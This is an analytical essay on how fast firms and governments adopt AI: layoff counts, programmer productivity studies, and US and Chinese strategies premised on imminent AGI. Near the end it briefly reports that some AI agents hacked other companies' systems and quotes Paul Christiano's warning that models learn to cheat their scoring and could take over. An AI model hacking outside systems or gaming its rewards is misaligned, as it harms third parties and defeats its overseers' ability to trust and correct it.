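The best-known explanation of why firms can be slow to benefit from rapid progress in AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the industrial revolution, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to take decades to change the economy because firms have to learn to use it.

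### AI as a normal technology

In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan separates four stages that move at different speeds. Developers can improve a model's capabilities within months. Companies then have to turn the model into a product, such as an agent that writes code. Early adopters find out by trial and error what the product is good for. Finally, organisations rebuild their work around the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has barely begun for AI.

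His example is the electrified factory. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and changed nothing else, which did not work. It took them 40 years to learn that electricity can go wherever a machine needs it, and that they could therefore lay out the factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

Poor reliability also slows adoption. An agent that scores 70% on a test might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm could safely hand those tasks over. Or it might fail at random on three attempts in ten, so a person would have to check everything. Most tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured consistency and similar qualities in models released over about two years, and found that reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points while accuracy rose sharply.

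In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply the theory to programmers, who decide what to build, write the code, test it, and take responsibility for the result. AI has mostly sped up writing code, which Narayanan estimates is about a third of the job. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, a programmer could produce at most 50% more.

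### The replies

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that they looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis needs committees, a contract and staff training, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

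Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to *AI as Normal Technology* warns that surveys of this kind often count trivial uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors may have changed their habits since, but the gap between 12% and 76% suggests that the two surveys measured very different things.

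The AI Futures Project also argues that the average firm matters less than AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI speeds up research inside the companies that build it, slow adoption elsewhere will not delay that research. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* adds that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Evidence from 2026 supported each side where its argument was already strongest. METR's finding that AI had sped up research at Anthropic supports the AI Futures Project's view of AI companies, while most of the data on other firms fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. The two sides still disagree about whether advances inside an AI company can remove obstacles outside it. Narayanan points out that trials of a new medicine often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent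 AI to influence governments to cut red tape, which nothing in 2026 has tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change support for their theory, because it is about how people use AI. Only evidence about firms and workers can count against it, though they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### How many firms use AI

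About 25% of American businesses used AI in late 2026, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading, according to Census Bureau data in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover every business function, so the figure isn't directly comparable with figures from before the change. In computing and publishing, more than 60% of firms used AI.

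Gallup surveys employees rather than businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. The 53% figure is higher than the Census Bureau's partly because a large firm employs many people but counts as one business. Workers also use AI without telling their employers. Fortune (2025) reported a study in which employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions.

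Neither survey measures how much work AI does. Slides by Narayanan give an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That estimate predates the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so the share is probably higher now.

Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. These answers rely on managers' own judgement, and a flat share does not prove that AI has stopped helping. If every firm in an industry uses the same tool to cut costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, as happened with most of the innovations that Nordhaus studied.

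### Two studies of programmers

One company's attempt to double its programmers' output shows how quickly a willing firm can change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose technology chief set the target in June 2025, with a 12-month deadline. The chief measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that pass review and join the company's software. The company gave its staff AI coding tools with no spending limits.

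He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Average monthly output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026.

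That estimate is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI. Two other methods, which compared AI users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable setting for AI, yet the gain in code begun before 2022 was only 12% and not statistically significant.

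Code review became the constraint. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues could not measure security flaws or how hard the code would be to maintain.

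These results are partial evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that testing and accountability would be hard to automate. A company that automates much of its code review within a year has begun to reorganise. But the study does not show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined whether AI tools increased software releases as well as coding, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the versions that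 users can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which people must still review and finish what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human work. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, A is the code that AI helps to write and H is the human work of checking and releasing it. All three start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, Y rises by 26%, and no further amount of code can raise it noticeably more. Output would grow faster only if AI also took over some of the checking, as it did at He and colleagues' company.

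Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

### The claim that 95% saw no return

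In August 2025 many news reports said that 95% of organisations had earned nothing from generative AI. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. The report's key sentence, quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), says that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value while most had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact".

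That sentence is about trial projects, but the headline figure is about organisations, and one organisation may run many trials. The definition is also so demanding that the 95% would include projects that saved staff an hour a day, projects that nobody had tried to measure, and many projects that were only a few months old.

The sample was small and not random. Project NANDA interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. It reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated custom AI systems, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. Five per cent of 52 organisations is fewer than three. By the same figures, a quarter of the organisations that reached a pilot went on to full use.

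The 95% figure leaves out the personal chatbot accounts that employees at most of the companies were using, so it describes how often formal projects had produced a large, measured profit by mid-2025. McKinsey's 37% is much higher because it counts any effect on profit, however small.

### Counting layoffs attributed to AI

Many companies cut jobs and named AI as the reason. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs announced in the United States between May 2023 and October 2026. The figure may include cuts that never happened, and it leaves out hiring freezes. The table compares it with other counts.

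| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Announced American layoffs that employers linked to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a consultancy | Announced American job cuts for which employers cited AI, 2023 to November 2026 | About 214,000 |
| Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks technology layoffs | Technology layoffs in part of 2026 linked to AI in any way | 97,000 of 127,000 |
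| New York State | Workers in mass layoffs whose employer ticked a box for AI, March 2025 to May 2026 | 46 of about 25,000 |
| OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | AI-using employers that cut staff in the past year and called AI a major reason | About 1% |

The counts differ so much largely because their definitions differ. TechTarget (2026) explains that the Layoffs.fyi figure includes cuts that companies made to pay for AI, or because AI had disrupted their market. New York State asks employers directly on a legal form, and by late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked the box. Employers may have reasons to leave it blank, so the true share of layoffs caused by AI is probably above New York's 0.2%.

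Companies cited AI as a reason for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI models did not become less capable between May and October, so the technology cannot explain the fall. A few large announcements can change a month's total. Andy Challenger, an executive at the consultancy, also said in November that employers had moved from citing technology to citing the economy.

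The OECD's survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries is the best check on these claims because it includes firms that do not use AI. According to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), 11% of employers that used AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those that did not. Among the AI users, 39% had added staff. Of those that made cuts, 9% called AI a major reason and 24% a minor one.

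Some people have still lost jobs, or the chance of one, because of AI. Goldman Sachs found that employment in American call centres was 39% below its trend. Among employers in the OECD survey that said AI played any part in their cuts, 47% said inexperienced staff had suffered more and 9% said experienced staff had. Layoff counts leave out hiring freezes. Goldman Sachs used a model to estimate that affected industries were losing a total of about 11,000 jobs a month in June, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026).

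### Planning error or excuse

Some executives cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work later. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made small or moderate ones, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

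An executive who acts on a forecast that the evidence does not support makes a planning error, but one who needs to save money anyway and blames AI because it sounds better has not made a forecast. Surveys of stated reasons cannot distinguish these cases. In another survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it was better received than citing financial trouble.

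The details of a layoff are more revealing. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, and its chief executive mainly cited AI. But an activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the jobs were in Snap's augmented-reality unit rather than in the work AI does best. Intuit, which makes accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May. The press linked the cuts to AI, but Intuit's chief executive denied any connection.

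Block, a payments company, is a harder case. It cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder Jack Dorsey said AI made smaller teams possible. But the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Dorsey may still have believed what he said. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, as saying that chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype with it and never see the work needed to finish the product.

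Narayanan and Kapoor say that every story they examined of AI-driven layoffs among software engineers turned out to be wrong in this way. But they are arguing for a theory that predicts this result, and a company can have both motives. Cuts that pay for AI spending don't fit either description neatly. The company is short of money because it is investing in AI, so the layoffs are based on a forecast and will be a mistake if the investment fails.

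Rehiring is the clearest evidence that a company misjudged AI, because a company that only wanted to save money would have no reason to do it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. It kept the assistant, so its mistake was overestimating how much of the job AI could do well.

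Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that a new voice bot had made 45 call-centre jobs unnecessary. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised.

Nobody has a good count of such reversals. In *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, Hoque, Davenport and Scade say only that some employers have changed course. AlphaSense, which sells business research, reports that the research firm Forrester predicts companies will reverse more than half of the layoffs they attribute to AI.

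Cutting jobs early does not seem to raise returns on average. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study by the consultancy Gartner in which 80% of companies had reduced their workforce, with no link to higher returns. In Fortune (2026), a researcher who analysed millions of employee reviews argued that layoffs attributed to AI turn the remaining staff against the technology, which cancels the expected gain in productivity. Struggling companies are also more likely to cut jobs, so some of the poor results may have preceded the layoffs.

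### Firms that do not plan for better AI

The opposite mistake is to plan as though AI won't improve. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, argued in his newsletter One Useful Thing in 2024 that very few organisations took continued improvement seriously, even when they planned ten years ahead. He thought talk of superintelligence was partly to blame, because nobody can plan for it and doing nothing is easier. Few managers had spent the ten or so hours he thinks people need to learn what AI can do, and many had tried only old models. AI is also bad at some things that people find easy, so sceptics could always point to a failure.

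Mollick was describing conversations and gave no count. Later surveys suggest he is still right about most firms but no longer about the largest ones. In late 2026, only 28.2% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, slightly more than the 25% already using it. Some of the others, such as small roofing firms, may have little use for it. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, by contrast, 60% of executives had already cut jobs because of AI.

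If every firm counts equally, planning too little is probably the more common error, since nearly three-quarters of American businesses expected not to use AI at all and the OECD found that few firms had cut jobs because of it. Cutting jobs too early does more visible harm. Goldman Sachs found that people who lose jobs in occupations disrupted by technology take about a month longer to find work and lose more than 3% of their real earnings, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning* (2026). Employers also lose experienced people who knew how to check AI's output.

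How much a firm loses by waiting is harder to estimate. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average gain was about 1.5-fold three months after a developer started using AI and twofold after nine. If the gain grew because developers had more practice, a firm that starts a year late will stay behind for some time, but if it grew because the models improved, the firm could catch up quickly by buying the latest tools. He and colleagues could not separate the two causes, because the models improved while the developers were learning to use them.

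## National strategies built on rapid AI progress

Governments, like firms, have to plan for AI before they know how fast it will improve. American policy has drawn heavily on the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, is near, and that the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage. Critics argue that this belief distracts the United States from using the AI it already has.

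### How the race entered American policy

In August 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell called this outlook the "New Washington Consensus" in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He divides it into four claims: competition with China matters more than anything else, AGI will arrive soon, whoever builds it first will probably win, and America's great advantage is its control of the chips that train powerful AI.

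The chip export controls that the Biden administration imposed on China in October 2022 fit these claims closely. Graham Webster, who interviewed people from that administration for WIRED, reported that some officials thought a self-improving system or AGI "could be just over the technical horizon". They expected the controls to cost American companies sales and damage relations with China, but thought China building such a system first would be worse. Farrell suspects that self-improvement mattered most to them, because an AI that kept improving itself would give its owner a lead worth far more than the lost trade. Advanced chips also have ordinary military uses, so officials had reasons for the controls that did not depend on AGI.

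By 2024 members of Congress were talking about AGI too. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn collect examples in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 Foreign Affairs essay. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest predictions put it one to three years away. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for an effort to develop AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI.

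President Trump's officials adopted the idea of an AI race but not the term AGI. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released that July, says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. In December, Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) linked leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". His June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

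In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately slow the growth of AI's capabilities, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Trump rejected the idea the next day, 13 September, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown*. Later that month, at the United Nations, he refused to join what he called a "globalist scheme to control AI", as Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'* reported.

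On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to control what their models can do, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The promises are not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump*. Trump talked about the AI race in his speech, but these commitments do not mention it. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*).

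The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers use superintelligence to mean AI far more capable than people, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the legal meaning has not changed. The new term therefore covers ordinary software, such as a program that flags suspicious tax returns, and its use in a federal document does not show whether the officials who wrote it expect AI to surpass humans.

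### The case against the race

Horowitz and Kahn first argue that a government aiming for AGI cannot know how close it is to the goal or when it has reached it, because researchers do not agree on what AGI is. Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions ranging from human-level intelligence to a new form of life.

They then argue that AI will probably advance in many steps, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and that the inventor of such a technology rarely keeps the benefits. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built his combustion engine in 1876, but the first company to dominate the car market was Ford, an American firm whose main innovations were in production. If AI follows this pattern, the United States could build the best models and still fall behind a country that uses AI better. They recommend treating the competition with China as a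 marathon and funding civil servant training, replacements for old government computer systems, AI purchases for public services, and university research.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar argument with Selina Xu in The New York Times in August 2025. They worried that Silicon Valley was "bypassing crucial opportunities" to use existing technology, while China was much less concerned with surpassing human intelligence. Schmidt had also told an interviewer that China was focused on "taking AI and applying it to everything", according to R&D World. Only months before the Times article, he had written in The Wall Street Journal that AI as capable as the world's top scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade. His change of mind mattered because he had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Farrell thinks he did more than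 anyone to spread the consensus.

Farrell is mainly concerned about harm to alliances and trade. Officials who expected a decisive lead in AI within a few years had little reason to protect America's other sources of influence. But China controls most of the supply of rare earths, metals that much of modern industry needs, and by the summer of 2025 the United States was withdrawing some of its threats to keep that supply coming.

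The critique is weakest in its claim that the race has taken money and attention from adoption. The White House wrote in the *Action Plan* that slow adoption, especially in large organisations, was often the bottleneck for AI, which is close to what Horowitz and Kahn argue. The plan includes test sites for new AI tools, tax guidance to encourage AI training and exports of American AI to allies. In February 2026 American officials promoted those exports at a summit in India (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). On the day of the accord Trump also ordered the creation of America.gov, a website where people can ask an AI for federal services (National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology*, 2026).

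Agencies can ignore these plans. To show that the race crowds out adoption, the critics would need to compare federal spending on each, which neither pair of writers does. The comparison would be difficult because much of the spending serves both. Data centres train new models and also run AI for customers, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that investment in chips and electricity helps the whole industry.

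### What China has promised

China's best-known plan for using AI is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, released on 26 August 2025. Its targets are for adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered a "smart economy and smart society" stage by 2035. *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), a China Daily article on the government's English-language website, gives the same figures.

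The 70% target includes smart devices such as phones, computers, cars and watches, so China could come close to it simply because people replace their old phones. Reaching it would not mean that 70% of firms use AI. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, points out that the State Council did not explain how to measure adoption.

Chinese officials have since given very different figures for AI adoption. In July 2026 the national planning agency put it above 80% in key industries, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026). Later that year an industry ministry official said more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both figures may be right if they measure different things. The 30% is also not comparable with the 25% of American businesses that use AI, because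 the American figure includes very small firms.

Subsidies also account for some of China's AI adoption. The country's largest technology companies have spent tens of billions of yuan subsidizing AI services, including very cheap drinks for people who order through a chatbot (People's Daily Online's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy*, 2026). These customers count as AI users, but ordering a drink through a chatbot adds little to the economy.

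China is also competing to build the most advanced AI. In its AI Plus plan, the State Council backs research on new kinds of model, AI chips and very large computing clusters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees with Schmidt that the United States concentrates too narrowly on language models, but found that China is still pursuing AGI by several routes. These include AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns from the physical world through robots. In the robot approach, putting robots in factories is both a way to adopt AI and a way to pursue AGI. The two countries' strategies therefore differ less than Schmidt and Xu suggest.

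### What 2026 did to the critique

In September 2025 Horowitz and Kahn described the best language models as shallow in their reasoning, unreliable in unfamiliar situations and unable to keep learning. They saw GPT-5 as a normal improvement rather than a breakthrough. The table compares the critics' main claims with what had happened by December 2026.

| Claim in 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models reason shallowly. | Overtaken for work with checkable answers. The longest time horizon METR measured rose from about 2 hours for GPT-5 to 27 hours, on harder tasks. |
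| Advances are likely to be gradual. | Doubtful. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's help with research. |
| There is no clear path to AI that surpasses humans. | Overtaken for many tasks in mathematics and programming, but not for work that is hard to score. |
| Nobody agrees on what AGI is. | Still true. |
| AI's benefits depend on adoption. | Still true. About a quarter of American businesses use AI. |

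Schmidt and Xu could have made the same case for adopting AI even if they expected AGI by 2030. If models improve quickly while most firms barely use them, each year of delay wastes more of what the models can do, so rapid progress makes training and better data systems more valuable.

The advice to run a marathon depends much more on slow progress because AI, unlike an engine, now helps to develop its successor. If one country's developers are six months ahead and AI lets them work twice as fast as their rivals, after a year they will be 18 months ahead, measured at the rivals' pace. Officials had this scenario in mind in 2022, and developments in 2026 have made it easier to take seriously.

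But a lead grows this way only if rivals cannot catch up by copying or by using similar tools. After nearly four years of chip controls, China's Moonshot still claimed that its Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models. This suggests that a lead in released models lasts months rather than decades, which supports Horowitz and Kahn's doubt that any country could lock out the others. The American companies may have stronger unreleased models, however, so Kimi K3 does not prove that their overall lead is small.

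### The case for expecting speed

If fast progress is even fairly likely, a government that plans only for slow change takes a serious risk, because it cannot train inspectors or write good laws quickly. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 100-fold while a law spent two years in a legislature. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

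Some of the strongest warnings come from people who know the technology well. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, forecast in 2025 that by 2027 AI could do most economically valuable tasks on a computer and would make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the scoring.

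Christiano's warning is a judgement rather than a measurement, and "high" could mean many things. Brundage's forecast still has a year to run, and current models fall short of it on office work that is hard to score. But the case for preparing doesn't depend on either man being right. If a ministry thought there was a one-in-ten chance of AI on that scale by 2029, it would still be worth paying for people who can test advanced models.

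Neither warning is a reason to race, since someone can believe that AGI is close and conclude that governments should slow down. Brundage made his forecast in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House that Horowitz helped to edit. In the same chapter, Brundage argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety, which becomes more dangerous as AI improves.

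Sarah Kreps disagrees with him about speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each country is unsure what its rivals can do and may misjudge them, and that faster, more open progress would shorten it. The editors think the answer depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely. Competition has made Anthropic less open, since the company withheld most of METR's strongest evidence from the public to avoid helping other developers.

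James Fearon questions whether there would be a winner. He argues that even a country with a huge advantage from AGI could not safely attack a rival that has nuclear weapons. Its AI would have to find and destroy every weapon on the first attempt with an untested plan, while the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its control systems off any network. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, whichever country built it first.

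Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief can start a war. If Chinese leaders thought an American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack the AI's data centres even if Fearon is right. According to Fortune, Schmidt and two co-authors warned in March 2025 that a Manhattan Project for AGI could backfire for the same reason. An American president makes this fear worse by announcing that there will be no second place.

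### How one story takes over

Companies that need money have a reason to promote the most exciting forecasts. A few more years of expected fast growth can double what investors will pay, as the worked example showed, and Goldfarb and Kirsch list a widely shared narrative among the warning signs of a bubble. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Altman told him that AGI would arrive during his term. That July, shortly before releasing GPT-5, Altman compared OpenAI's work to the Manhattan Project. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about the technology's present effects and makes its current path look inevitable. A company's financial interest in a forecast does not make the forecast wrong, and the companies have been right about a good deal of AI's progress.

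Officials may have a political reason to support a race to AGI even if they think AGI is unlikely. If an official supports a costly race and AGI does not arrive, the country has wasted money, but she can argue that she was being careful. If she opposes the race and China builds AGI first, people will blame her for a historic defeat. When Chinese officials hear calls for a race, they have the same reason to hurry.

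People who fear AI have also strengthened the belief that AGI is near. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that those who warned AGI was close meant to slow its development but sped it up instead. Their effect is hard to measure because companies and investors had plenty of other reasons to move fast, but a warning that AGI is near can also excite investors.

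Research money can also concentrate attention. Farrell points to the influence of CSET, which combined arguments about the importance of AGI with studies of China's dependence on foreign chips. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped fund CSET, and his foundation, Good Ventures, has also given money to the RAND initiative behind the 2025 collection. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, and the collection's contributors do disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous.

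People in the US government now have little to gain from expressing doubt about rapid AI progress. On 8 October 2026, Trump wrote that the White House regarded anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". He named no penalty, and the dispute was only about terminology, but an analyst who must call every existing system "super intelligence" will find it awkward to write that superintelligence is a long way off.

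The expectation of rapid AI progress is much less dominant outside government. Foreign Affairs and The New York Times published critics of it in 2025, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser behind Biden's chip controls, has since proposed with Tal Feldman that Washington plan for a set of possible futures. Even the White House's *Action Plan* proposed a research centre to study a range of possible effects on jobs.

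### What a single story costs

A government that is sure of the timing may give up choices it will want later. If chip controls hold Chinese AI back by three years and AGI is two years away, the United States gets there first. If AGI is 15 years away, Chinese companies have plenty of time to develop their own chips while the controls keep American competitors out of the market. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security, argues more generally that even a delay in superintelligence would change which policy is best. Chip controls may still be right for military reasons, but officials who expect AGI soon will not think hard about the controls' long-term effects.

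Trump's refusal of international limits is a similar case, because it may be difficult to reopen talks after years of telling allies and rivals that the United States will accept no controls. Sebastian Mallaby argues in *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that Washington wants to stay ahead of China, reassure an anxious public and keep innovation going, and that these goals conflict. If winning the race always comes first, officials never have to weigh these goals against each other.

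A fixed story also changes how people read evidence. When a Chinese company releases a strong model, a supporter of the race sees proof that the United States must go faster and tighten its controls. The same supporter would take a weak Chinese model as proof that the controls work, so neither result could change the policy. Critics can do the same. Some took GPT-5's modest reception in August 2025 as a sign that progress was ending, but that conclusion soon looked wrong.

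The Lawfare essay compares belief in imminent superintelligence to the Cold War domino theory that if one country turned communist, its neighbours would follow. American officials relied on that theory when they supported coups in Latin America and went to war in Vietnam. The comparison is a warning about how officials can reason from a simple story, but it is not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

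Missed AGI dates do the most harm to the people who issue warnings. The range Blumenthal quoted ends in September 2027, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. If those dates pass without anything the public recognises as AGI, officials may ignore a later warning backed by better evidence. They may also never agree on whether the date was missed, since companies can declare AGI achieved or redefine it. Altman called AGI "not a useful concept" in August 2025. Forecasts of something measurable, such as a time horizon, are safer because forecasters can find out how wrong they were.

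### If the story were a bubble instead

A belief that AI is only a bubble could mislead governments in much the same way. Chang reports in *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins* that Schmidt argued in December 2025 that the real bubble was in doubting AI. A minister who took the fall in chip shares in late 2026 as proof that AI does not work would have been wrong, because models' time horizons were lengthening as prices dropped. He might close the office that tests new models or cancel training for nurses and teachers, and he would have trouble rehiring the testers if he changed his mind.

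Similar pressures would also spread the story. Investors who have bet against AI shares profit when others lose faith in those shares, and few officials want to defend spending on an industry that has just lost savers a lot of money. People would see strong test results as marketing and every bankruptcy as confirmation of the story.

Rivalry between countries pushes them to race on AI, but it would not spread the belief that AI is a bubble in the same way. If the US government lost interest in AI, China's would have no new reason to do the same. Falling investment would slow dangerous uses as well as useful ones, so belief in a bubble would probably carry less risk of war or a careless release than a race. The harm would come from neglect, and governments would notice that harm late. Anyone who decided in 2002 that the internet was finished because its shares had crashed would have been wrong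 to stop preparing for it, even though they would have been right to avoid most telecoms companies.

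## Planning for several trajectories

A government that bases its strategy on a race to AGI, or on AI being a bubble, has planned for only one future. The usual alternative is scenario planning, in which planners describe several futures in some detail and check how each proposed decision would turn out in every one. Government agencies in the United States and France began doing this in the 1950s. The oil company Shell made the method famous when it coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used it, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

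A forecast estimates how likely something is and can be checked later, while a scenario describes a possible future and need not include a probability. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that planners need both. Planners don't need to know which scenario will happen if their plan works in all of them, but if it works only in some, they can ask forecasters how likely those are. For example, a ministry that would train its staff to use AI in every scenario doesn't need a forecast to decide that, but one that wants to close its call centres needs to know how soon AI can handle complaints.

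Forecasts are more useful when they describe what would follow from a particular event. In a small pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. An official with such an estimate knows in advance what a test result would mean.

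### Eight worlds from three questions

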